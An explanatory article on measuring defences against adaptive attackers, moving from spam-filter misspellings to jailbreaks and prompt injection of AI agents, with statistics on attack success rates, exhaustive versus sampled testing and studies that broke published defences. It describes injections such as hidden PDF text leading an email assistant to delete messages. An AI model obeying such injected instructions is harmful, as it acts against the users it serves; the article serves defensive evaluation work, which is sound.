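# Exhaustive and sampled evaluation of adaptive attackers: when testing every attack gives a guarantee

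## Attack success rates, adaptive attackers and worst cases

In a security evaluation, testers measure how well a defence works by attacking it and counting how often they succeed. A defence is any component or procedure meant to stop an attacker from getting a particular result, such as a filter that keeps junk mail out of an inbox or a rule that stops an AI assistant from sending money to a stranger. Testers usually report the results as percentages, and similar percentages can mean very different things depending on how the testers chose the attacks. They can sample attacks, search for one that works, or, if the set of possible attacks is finite, try them all.

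### A spam filter and its misspellings

Attacks on spam filters are an everyday example, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early demonstrations against simple spam classifiers to 2004. If a filter blocks a product's name, a sender who wants to advertise the product can misspell the name. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* gives the example of "m0rt gage" for "mortgage", which people read with little difficulty but most content-based filters fail to recognise.

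A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. This sender knows how the filter works, may change only the spelling of one word, and wants to deliver a message that a person can still read. Each allowed spelling is a perturbation, and the set of all of them is the perturbation space, P. When P is finite, each member, with every attacker choice fixed, is called a configuration. The evaluation also needs a success test, a rule for deciding whether each perturbation worked. Here, a perturbation works if the message reaches the inbox with the word still legible.

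P can be large even for a single word. In American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), Brian Hayes recounts a calculation by Rob Cockerham, who listed look-alike characters for each letter of "Viagra": 3 for the V, 12 for the I, 17 for each A, 2 for the G and 3 for the R. That gives 3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings. If the sender may also insert one of 192 characters at each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters, the count rises to about 6 × 10²⁰. Hayes doubted the larger figure because people could not read most of those strings. This is an objection to the threat model, since a sender who wants readers has no use for illegible strings, so they don't belong in P. Someone has to decide what P includes, and every number below depends on that decision.

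### Three numbers for one defence

Fix the filter and let P be the 62,424 substitution spellings. Write s(p) = 1 if spelling p succeeds and s(p) = 0 if it fails. Three quantities describe the filter:

- The attack success rate over a distribution D is the average of s(p) when the tester draws p from D.
- The success of a search is the largest s(p) among the spellings the search tried, which form some subset T of P.
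- The worst-case success is the largest s(p) over all of P. A perturbation that reaches it is a best response, the game theorist's term for a player's most successful option against a fixed opponent.

Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of the word. Suppose a filter blocks exactly those 113 and passes everything else. A tester who replays spellings from the old mail measures a success rate of 0%. A tester who draws uniformly from P measures at least 99.8%, since at most 113 of the 62,424 spellings are on the list. Almost any search finds a working spelling at once, and the worst-case success is 1. All of these numbers are correct, but the 0% describes the mail Hayes had already received. A reader can learn very little from an attack success rate quoted without its distribution.

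The search result can't exceed the worst case, because T is a subset of P and the largest value in a subset is at most the largest value in the whole set. The sampled rate can't exceed the worst case either, because an average is never larger than its largest term. Either the sampled rate or the search result can be the larger of the two, since a poor search can miss successful attacks that a random sample happens to include. This argument assumes that the search stays inside P and that the success test is correct. For example, if the threat model requires legible strings, an illegible string that reaches the inbox doesn't count.

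Real evaluations cover many messages. Each message x then has its own space P(x), the search produces one attack a(x) for it, and the tester averages over messages. The inequality holds for every message, so it holds for the average:

average of s(x, a(x)) ≤ average of [max over p in P(x) of s(x, p)]

An adaptive attacker's success rate is calculated by taking the best attack for each message, then averaging over messages. The order matters because different attacks can succeed on different messages. Suppose one trick beats the filter on half the messages and another trick beats it on the other half. A tester who reports each trick separately records two success rates of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right trick for each message succeeds 100% of the time. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, recommends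 running many attacks and averaging over the best one for each image.

A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so s(p) becomes a probability and the number of tries matters. If one try succeeds with probability q, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. With q at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses, while the other scored 31% using a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model plain requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the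 requests.

### The same quantities as accuracy

Researchers who work on classifiers usually report accuracy, the share of inputs a system gets right. High numbers now favour the defender, and the inequalities turn round. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, who needed the notation for a defence against typos, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs on which the classifier f gives the correct label y under every allowed perturbation:

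robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [min over p in P(x) of 1[f(p) = y]]

The term 1[f(p) = y] equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single misclassified perturbation makes the minimum 0. If any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, robust accuracy is 1 minus the average worst-case success.

Computing that minimum is hard in general, so researchers approach it from both sides. From above they use a heuristic attack, a search that comes with no promise of finding the best perturbation. Whatever it misses still counts as correct, so accuracy under a heuristic attack is at least the robust accuracy. From below they use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation in P(x) changes the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which it finds a proof. Some safe inputs may defeat the verifier, so this number can be too low.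 It can't be too high, provided the verifier never certifies an input that some perturbation breaks. Together:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a heuristic attack

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation (2026)* reports lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of its classifiers, using AutoAttack, an established attack method, for the upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives the upper bound as 1 − E, where E is the fraction of inputs on which an attack succeeds. For example, if an attack breaks 250 of 1,000 inputs and a verifier certifies 600 others, the robust accuracy on those 1,000 inputs is between 60% and 75%. Neither method determines whether the remaining 150 inputs are robust.

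For two of the image classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), every test image had either a successful attack or a certificate at every perturbation size tested. The upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack were therefore equal, which gave the exact accuracy for those images and perturbations.

An attack proves that s(p) = 1 for some p in P, while a certificate proves that s(p) = 0 for every p in P. One delivered spelling is enough to prove the first claim, and anyone who doubts the result can send the message again. For the spam filter, the second claim covers 62,424 spellings. It is still unproven after 62,423 of them have failed, unless the tester has an argument that ties the last spelling to the others. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its faults, often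 serves as an "existence proof" with no measurement intended. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most an empirical evaluation can do for a defence is try hard to break it and fail.

### Why the attacker moves second

An adaptive attacker chooses the attack based on how the defence works or how it has responded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines the term more strictly on timing. The attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. Hayes gives a simple example in American Scientist, in which a hand-written rule rejects mail with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line and the next mailing advertises "Cheap softwares!!"

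This order of moves follows from how people use defences. A filter has to be running before the mail arrives, and a sender with a test account can try many spellings against it. The opposite order would make almost any defence look better than it is, because if the sender had to commit to one spelling first, a filter could be perfect by blocking only that spelling. So the tester holds the defence fixed and looks for the maximum over P, and a defender choosing among several filters should prefer the one with the smallest maximum. Once the defender changes the filter, the old maximum no longer applies, and the tester needs a new adaptive attack against the new version.

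A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including, in NIST's definition, the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and may only be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. Few spammers have white-box knowledge of a commercial filter, but NIST assumes it because this lets testers examine a system against worst-case adversaries. Nasr and colleagues appeal to an older convention in security, which they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Testers assume the adversary knows the design, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker.

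Knowing how the filter works helps an attacker search faster, but it doesn't change the maximum success over P. The best spelling works equally well whether the sender read the filter's source code or guessed. A tester who knows the worst-case success therefore doesn't need to estimate what attackers know, as long as P contains everything their knowledge would let them send.

### Agents that read untrusted text

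Much of the current work on adaptive attackers concerns AI agents that call tools. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop with software functions, such as one that reads a calendar and another that sends email. The model picks a tool and its arguments, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's input before it picks the next step. The developer's instructions and the outside data arrive in the same stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF whose hidden text leads an email assistant to delete its user's messages.

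The terms used for spam also apply to prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment (2026)* assumes an attacker who can write arbitrary content into what the agent reads and who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. The attacker cannot alter the user's task, the model's weights or the program that executes the agent's actions. An attack succeeds when the agent completes the attacker's task, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which that happens.

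P is the awkward part because "arbitrary content" includes every text anyone could write. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older image problems, where an attacker might change each pixel by at most 8/255 and a misclassification was easy to recognise. Researchers on language models almost always leave the space unbounded, and they often use another model to judge whether an output is harmful. The judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate. If attacks succeed half the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60% on average. Tool calls are easier to judge. Kurakin and colleagues count a success only when the agent calls one particular tool with almost exactly the specified arguments.

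The success rate measured on a fixed sample of attacks can be far lower than the rate an adaptive attacker achieves. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections, most of them from live websites, and replayed them against seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection in response to what the agent had done, with at most 64 attempts per task, and success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The low figures are a fair estimate of how often attacks like those already on the web succeed, but not of how often an attacker targeting a particular agent would.

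Other groups have found the same pattern. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with an adaptive search. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, reports that new attacks developed on one set of tasks succeeded 81% of the time on another set, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. On a different selection of attacker goals, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Those tests used a model from 2024, and models have since become harder to fool. Kurakin and colleagues report that by fall 2026, attacks carried over from a public red-teaming contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own attacker, a team of AI agents that share notes while they search, still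 found attacks that worked, and it did better when the attacking model was more capable.

An adaptive attack can also do worse than a fixed one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents (2026)* tested Progent, a defence that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. On average, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the hand-written adaptive attack 2.6%. With three runs per condition, the difference may be noise. Either way, 2.6% is not an upper bound on attack success against Progent, because an attacker free to use either attack would do at least as well as the better of the two, and the experiment did not include the rest of P.

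## What it shows when a sample or a search finds no successful attack

A tester tries 24 attacks on a defence and all of them fail. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but a real attacker can still use the attacks in P that the tester didn't try. If the tester picked the 24 at random from P, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate across P. If the 24 came from a search, no such calculation exists, even though a good search is usually much more likely than a random sample to find a successful attack.

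### The upper limit after zero successes

Let r be the true attack success rate over a distribution D. A single draw fails with probability 1 − r, so n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The larger r is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 24 the limit is 11.7%. If the defence let through more than 11.7% of the attacks in D, 24 random draws would all fail less than one time in twenty. With n = 300 the limit is about 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for larger n the limit is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a success rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million failures in a row.

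According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and recorded no successful attack. If we treat the scenarios as independent draws from the attacks the agent will meet, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate. This is a strong result, but it is still consistent with a success rate of one in fifty.

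Repeated runs of the same attack may not be independent trials. Suppose one attack in five always works and the other four never do. If a tester draws three attacks at random and runs each 100 times, all 300 runs fail with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Putting n = 300 into the formula would then give a limit of 1%, although the true rate is 20%. Only the three draws are independent, so the correct n is 3, which gives a limit of 63%.

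The limit also holds only for D, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from D. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, compared random errors with chosen ones in programming by example, where software infers a program from a few inputs and outputs. For example, a spreadsheet user types the first names for two rows of full names, and the software fills in the rest. If someone changes one of those first names to the surname, the examples fit "take the second word" as well as "take the first", and the software may pick the wrong rule. On 30 constructed tasks, each with a close rival program of this sort, Si and Zhang tried 200 random typos per task, and the typos succeeded 0.0% of the time. An attacker who could see how the software chooses, and who changed one example, succeeded on all 30. A tiny upper limit on the harm from random typos would be correct here,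 but it wouldn't limit the harm from that attacker.

In the same study, the search found no successful attack on any of 66 public benchmark tasks when the attacker could change two examples. Si and Zhang give a 95% interval of 0% to 5.5% for the search's success rate, using a slightly different formula. When the attacker could change three examples, the search succeeded on all 66 tasks. The interval applies only to tasks of that kind with a two-change limit, so it can't be used to estimate the success rate with three changes.

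### One bad configuration in 256

Suppose an attacker has eight yes-or-no choices, so that P has 2⁸ = 256 configurations, and exactly one of them defeats the defence. A tester who draws fifty at random without replacement has a 50/256 chance of including that one. About 80% of the time, the tester misses it and reports that all fifty attacks failed.

For fifty failures, the formula gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate under uniform sampling. This limit holds, because the actual rate is 1/256, or 0.4%. But an attacker who knows the defence doesn't sample uniformly and will choose the one configuration that works, so the worst-case success rate is 1.

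Sampling finds common weaknesses. If 26 of the 256 configurations worked, fifty draws would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If only one worked, the tester would have to draw 244 of the 256 to have a 95% chance of finding it. At that point it makes little sense to stop, because testing the other twelve would show whether any configuration works, provided that the list is complete and every verdict is reliable.

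### Small rates and many attempts

Attackers rarely stop after one try, and at a limit of 1% per try, their chance of success compounds to 63% over 100 independent tries. The limit is the success rate at which all n of the tester's tries would fail with probability 5%, so at that rate an attacker who also makes n tries gets through 95% of the time. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore can't rule out that the defence nearly always fails within 300 attempts.

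Measured success rates rise steeply with more attempts, though less steeply than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for an earlier Claude model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts with the same 4.7% chance would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. The difference is probably because some targets are easier to attack than others. If each attempt succeeded 9.4% of the time against half the targets and never against the other half, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but no number of attempts would raise the success rate above 50%.

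Finding no successful attack in one setting doesn't show that attacks will fail in another, so the setting matters as much as the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

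Few developers publish such curves. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, Anthropic gave injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for one benchmark and at 1 and 200 for others, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

A tester who can't afford a thousand attempts per target can try to extrapolate from a hundred. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this for jailbreaks. They let each harmful request have its own success probability θ per attempt and assume that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N, and for large N this average shrinks in proportion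 to N^(−α). Once the tester has estimated α and measured the success rate at n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is:

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share of requests with no successful attack falls from 40% to about 20% after 1,000 attempts. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities near zero, so the overall success rate rises slowly with more attempts.

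Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two small language models and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which plugs each request's observed success rate into the compounding formula, was off by 12.04 points. Its weakness is that when all 100 attempts on a request fail, it gives an estimated success probability of zero for any number of further attempts.

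Their data also show that the ranking of attacks after one attempt can change by the fifteenth. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters in the request did worse on the first attempt than a trained attack generator. It overtook the generator by the fifteenth attempt, and by the thousandth it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the generator. The models are old and small, and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests and one attack pipeline.

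This compounding requires a success rate above zero. If no member of P works, every attempt will fail, and a finite run of failures can't distinguish that case from a very small success rate. Some published guarantees have assumed that the rate is zero. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses, came with a certificate that assumed a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two older open models. The success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero, and one of their fitted curves levels off at 1.3%. They replace the certificate's assumed zero with a small probability ε that the tester has to estimate, which makes the guarantee weaker but its premise more believable.

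### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A tester can learn more from a failed attack than that it failed. Because a language model's outputs vary, each query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and two queries that both failed in testing may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability and use it to predict unwanted behaviour at a scale nobody has tested. They can often find this probability without waiting for the behaviour to occur, because the model assigns a probability to any given harmful answer and the tester can read that value directly.

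To forecast the worst query among many, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. So the tester measures perhaps 1,000 queries, fits a line through the ten highest scores, and extends it to predict how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries would be.

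To test this, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of queries to forecast the worst query in larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including evaluation sets of only 100, 72% were. Underestimates are the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

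This goes well beyond what the zero-success formula can do, but like the formula, it requires the queries at deployment to come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt. An attacker who reads the model's refusals and rewrites the query draws from a different distribution, which changes with every reply.

### What an empty search is worth

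The 3/n rule has no equivalent for searches. A search chooses each attack based on how the previous ones failed, so 300 failed steps aren't 300 independent draws from a fixed distribution. A search that finds no successful attack shows only that worst-case success is at least 0, which was already known. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a successful attack if one existed.

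Suppose a tester thinks it 90% likely that a defence has a weakness, and the search would find an existing weakness with probability d. After the search comes back empty, the probability that there is a weakness is:

0.9 × (1 − d) / (0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1)

This drops to 8% if d is 99%, but only to 74% if d is 69%. The 69% comes from Nasr and colleagues, who ran an automated search and a human red-teaming contest on a common subset of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nobody knows how well that figure applies to other defences, and nobody has measured d for most searches.

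Large numbers of attempts don't replace that measurement. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. The zero-success formula would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%, but only for attempts like those. Willison thought the labs' training against injection appeared to make attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Dziemian (2026) describes a larger contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

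### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on how much null results are worth comes from retesting defences that had them. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the original evaluations used fixed lists of known attacks, and others used generic optimization attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed the changes, and human contestants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

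The adaptive search succeeded against several kinds of defence. Two of them change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist attacks, it succeeded 100% of the time. It also got past three of the four detectors that screen text for attacks more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

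Tests of MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a dummy request and compares the tool calls, help separate the effect of an attacker's knowledge from the effect of persistence. Searches succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design. A tester who ran only the first test would have understated the worst-case success rate by at least 19 percentage points.

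These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own evaluation and the benchmarks differ. They also deliberately used large computing budgets, because they wanted to find out whether a defence can be broken. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) think the effort an attack takes deserves more attention. A model broken on the first attempt and one broken only on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate at a budget of ten attempts, although the second takes far more work to break. The researchers count the arithmetic operations an attack needs before it succeeds on half of a set of harmful requests. A gradient-based attack needed 20 trillion operations per request against a model with half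 a billion parameters and 400 trillion against a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. With ready-made prompt templates, the same increase in size raised the number only from 8 trillion to 23 trillion.

The disagreement is partly about who the attacker is. Making attacks unprofitable can deter a spammer, but mostly won't deter a determined adversary with one valuable target. Estimates of how much compute an attack needs also depend on which attacks were tried and for how long. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a gradient-based attack never succeeded on half of the requests within ten steps, so Ehghaghi and colleagues record the compute it needs as infinite, though that figure applies only to this attack with a ten-step limit. An attack that has another language model rewrite the prompt needed much less compute. It succeeded on half of the requests after 31 trillion operations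 and on 98% after ten steps.

### What an attacker learns between rounds

Repeated attempts help an attacker because each one is another chance to succeed, and each failure can also provide information for the next attempt. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark that can separate these two effects. It has 21 scenarios in which one language model does a task, such as sorting support tickets or scoring vendors, while another controls some of the text it reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and keeps a memory of all earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round without any. Three models each played attacker and defender in every pairing, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

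If the test had stopped after the first round, the attack success rates would have been 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and the curve was still rising when the budget ran out.

Jain and colleagues then removed the attacker's memory in three scenarios but still gave it 15 attempts. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles with its memory and 0 of 36 without it, so nearly all of its success in those scenarios came from learning rather than from repeated attempts. The zero-success formula gives an upper limit of 8% on the success rate when 0 of 36 battles are won. That limit is fair for attackers without memory, but the attacker with memory won 36% of its battles against the same defenders.

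The benchmark also helps explain why replaying old attacks so often finds nothing. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles. The inputs worked again 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, and 12% of the time against the other models. A tester who replays last year's successful attacks on a new model is therefore mostly measuring how poorly attacks transfer between models.

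Adding different attackers also helped, because each missed successful inputs that the others found. The best single attacking model found 15, 16 and 24 distinct successful inputs against the three defenders, while all three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53 in three times as many battles. Jain and colleagues add that an attacking model can only find what it is able and willing to write, and these models sometimes refuse to attack. The results don't distinguish these refusals from successful defences.

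### Greedy search and exact search

A search can also fail because it gets no feedback to guide it. In the example with 256 configurations, suppose the defence's replies reveal how many of the eight choices the attacker has right. An attacker who flips one choice at a time and keeps each change that helps will reach the bad configuration in at most nine tests. If every reply is just "blocked", the defence has the same weakness, but flipping one choice at a time is no better than guessing.

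Si and Zhang show this happening in 30 programming-by-example tasks they built, in which the attacker has to change two examples before the software picks the wrong program. Each task has six examples with three possible replacements each, which makes 18 single changes and 135 pairs, or 153 candidate attacks. Greedy search picks the most damaging single change and then the best second change to go with it. It succeeded on none of the 30 tasks, while exact search, which tried all 153 candidates, succeeded on all 30. With seven examples per task, there were 210 candidates and the results were the same.

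Greedy search failed because no single change does visible damage. The harm appears only when a second change makes one program outweigh another, so at the first step the change greedy search needs scores no better than the others. A search that kept the 32 most promising partial attacks at each step, instead of one, matched the exact search in every comparison. Without the exact result, a tester could not have known that 32 were enough. The exact search covered only the replacements on its list, and because the examples are text, the number of possible replacements is unlimited.

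The search also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Automated attackers usually have a language model judge each reply, and *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes a defence that targets this judge. When the defence detects an attack, it sends back a harmless reply that looks like compliance instead of refusing. In the paper's experiments, this nearly eliminated verified successes for three well-known attack programs, some of which stopped early because their judge wrongly classed a reply as a success. The defence may be useful against automated attackers, but a search that fails because of it is weak evidence that the underlying model is secure. The model was still vulnerable, and an attacker who checks the outcome directly, for instance by looking at whether an email arrived, isn't fooled.

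### Where search comes close to the truth

For some systems, researchers can check how much a search misses by comparing it with the exact answer. In image classification, an attacker wants the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's output. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, computed the exact smallest change for small networks trained on two standard sets of small images, then ran seven heuristic attacks and kept the best result for each image. A heuristic can't underestimate the smallest change, because any successful change it finds is at least that large. The average overestimate was between 2.04% and 4.65%, and it was very consistent across images.

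If the closest successful attack found by any of the seven methods is at distance 1.00, the closest one that exists is typically at around 0.96 to 0.98. A search that finds no attack well within that distance is good evidence that none exists there. Marro and Lombardi suggest using attacks in this way as an approximate substitute for a proof. A substitute is useful because, as they also show, proving that no attack exists for a common type of network belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no short proof in general, even though a successful attack can be checked quickly.

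We can't assume that the few per cent also applies to language models. An image attack can follow the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to do the most damage, and a slightly better change usually brings a slightly better result. Nasr and colleagues point out that a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a language model's behaviour, and that gradient methods are still unreliable for text.

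A search can miss successful attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran an established attack on an image classifier, limiting the total change to each image, and it succeeded on 63.50% of images. They then also capped the change to any single colour value of a pixel. Every attack allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap can't raise the true worst-case success rate, yet the measured rate rose to 67.25%. The first search had therefore missed successful attacks on at least 3.75% of the images. Similarly, in poker, searching for a strategy that beats a program gives only a lower bound on how much the program can lose.

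### Why an empty search goes out of date

For a fixed defence and threat model, worst-case attack success is fixed, but the best result a search can reach improves as people build better searches. Nasr and colleagues overturned the near-zero results by applying existing attack ideas with more care and more computing power.

Many of these tests now use language models as attackers, so searches can improve whenever the models do. Kurakin and colleagues saw this when they ran their team of attacking agents on a more capable model. A search that found nothing in early 2026 may succeed if repeated with a model from the end of that year.

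Models have also become harder to attack. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, and The Decoder reports that the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Only people who switch to the new model get this protection. If a company tested an agent in January, found no successful attack, and still runs the same version in December, attackers can now search more effectively than the January test did.

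## When testing every attack gives a guarantee

A tester who runs all 256 configurations on a list, rather than a sample of fifty, can't miss the one that works, so a clean result supports a stronger claim, that no attack on the list works. The step from "I tested every configuration and none succeeded" to "no attack in the space succeeds" looks too obvious to need an argument, but it rests on six premises. Suppose a tester sends a spam filter all 62,424 look-alike spellings of "Viagra" and finds none in the inbox. Here are the premises, each with a way it could fail:

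1. The space is finite. Suppose the sender may also put any number of spaces between the letters, and the filter removes up to 100 of them. Tests with 1 to 100 spaces all fail, but a message with 101 gets through.
2. The list contains every member of the space. If the threat model lets the sender insert punctuation and the tester listed only substitutions, "V.iagra" isn't among the 62,424.
3. The tester ran every member. Suppose the mail server accepts 10,000 messages from one sender and silently drops the rest. The tester records 62,424 failures, although 52,424 of the messages never reached the filter.
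4. Each outcome is fixed, or the tester has a limit on its probability. Suppose the provider has two mail servers, one with an outdated filter, and sends each message to one of them at random. A spelling that beats the old filter then fails half the time, and a single test can easily miss it.
5. The tester judged success correctly. Suppose the tester's script looks only in the inbox, while some of the messages landed in a "Promotions" folder that people also read.
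6. The system the tester tried is the system the claim is about. If the provider updates the filter the next day, the result describes the old one.

In each example, every attack in the tester's report fails, yet a working attack exists. If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows by logic alone, regardless of how clever the attacker is, how much computing power the attacker has or how the tester ordered the list.

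Numerical software provides a real example outside security. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) measured the errors that software libraries make when they compute functions such as sines and logarithms. A single-precision number has 32 bits, which gives 2³² − 2²⁴, or about 4.3 billion, finite values. For single-precision functions of one number, they tried every value, so the largest error they report is an upper bound on the error for any input. Double precision has nearly 2⁶⁴ finite values, too many for any academic computer to try. Gladman and colleagues therefore searched for bad cases, and the largest error they found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. In practice, the first premise therefore requires a set small enough to test completely.

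Their results also show that a complete test can have a narrow scope. An AMD library computes the hyperbolic tangent correctly for every single-precision input when the computer rounds to the nearest number. When the computer rounds towards zero instead, the same function returns 1 for an input near 9.01, where the right answer is the largest single-precision number below 1. The exhaustive result still holds for rounding to nearest, but it doesn't cover a program that changes the rounding mode.

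The testing software can make the third premise false. Model checkers are programs that visit every reachable state of a design, and one of them, TLC, saves memory by storing a short fingerprint of each state. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already visited and never explores it. TLC reported a collision probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for one user's run, which Felipe (2025), in *Fingerprint collision*, dismissed as too small to matter. Crashed scripts and dropped messages are a much bigger worry. Testers can catch many of these failures by including messages that should get through, and by running the same list with the defence switched off, since the test is probably broken if nothing succeeds even then.

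### When the run may stop

A tester who only wants to know whether any attack works can stop at the first success. Without a success, the tester has to run the whole list, because even the last configuration may work.

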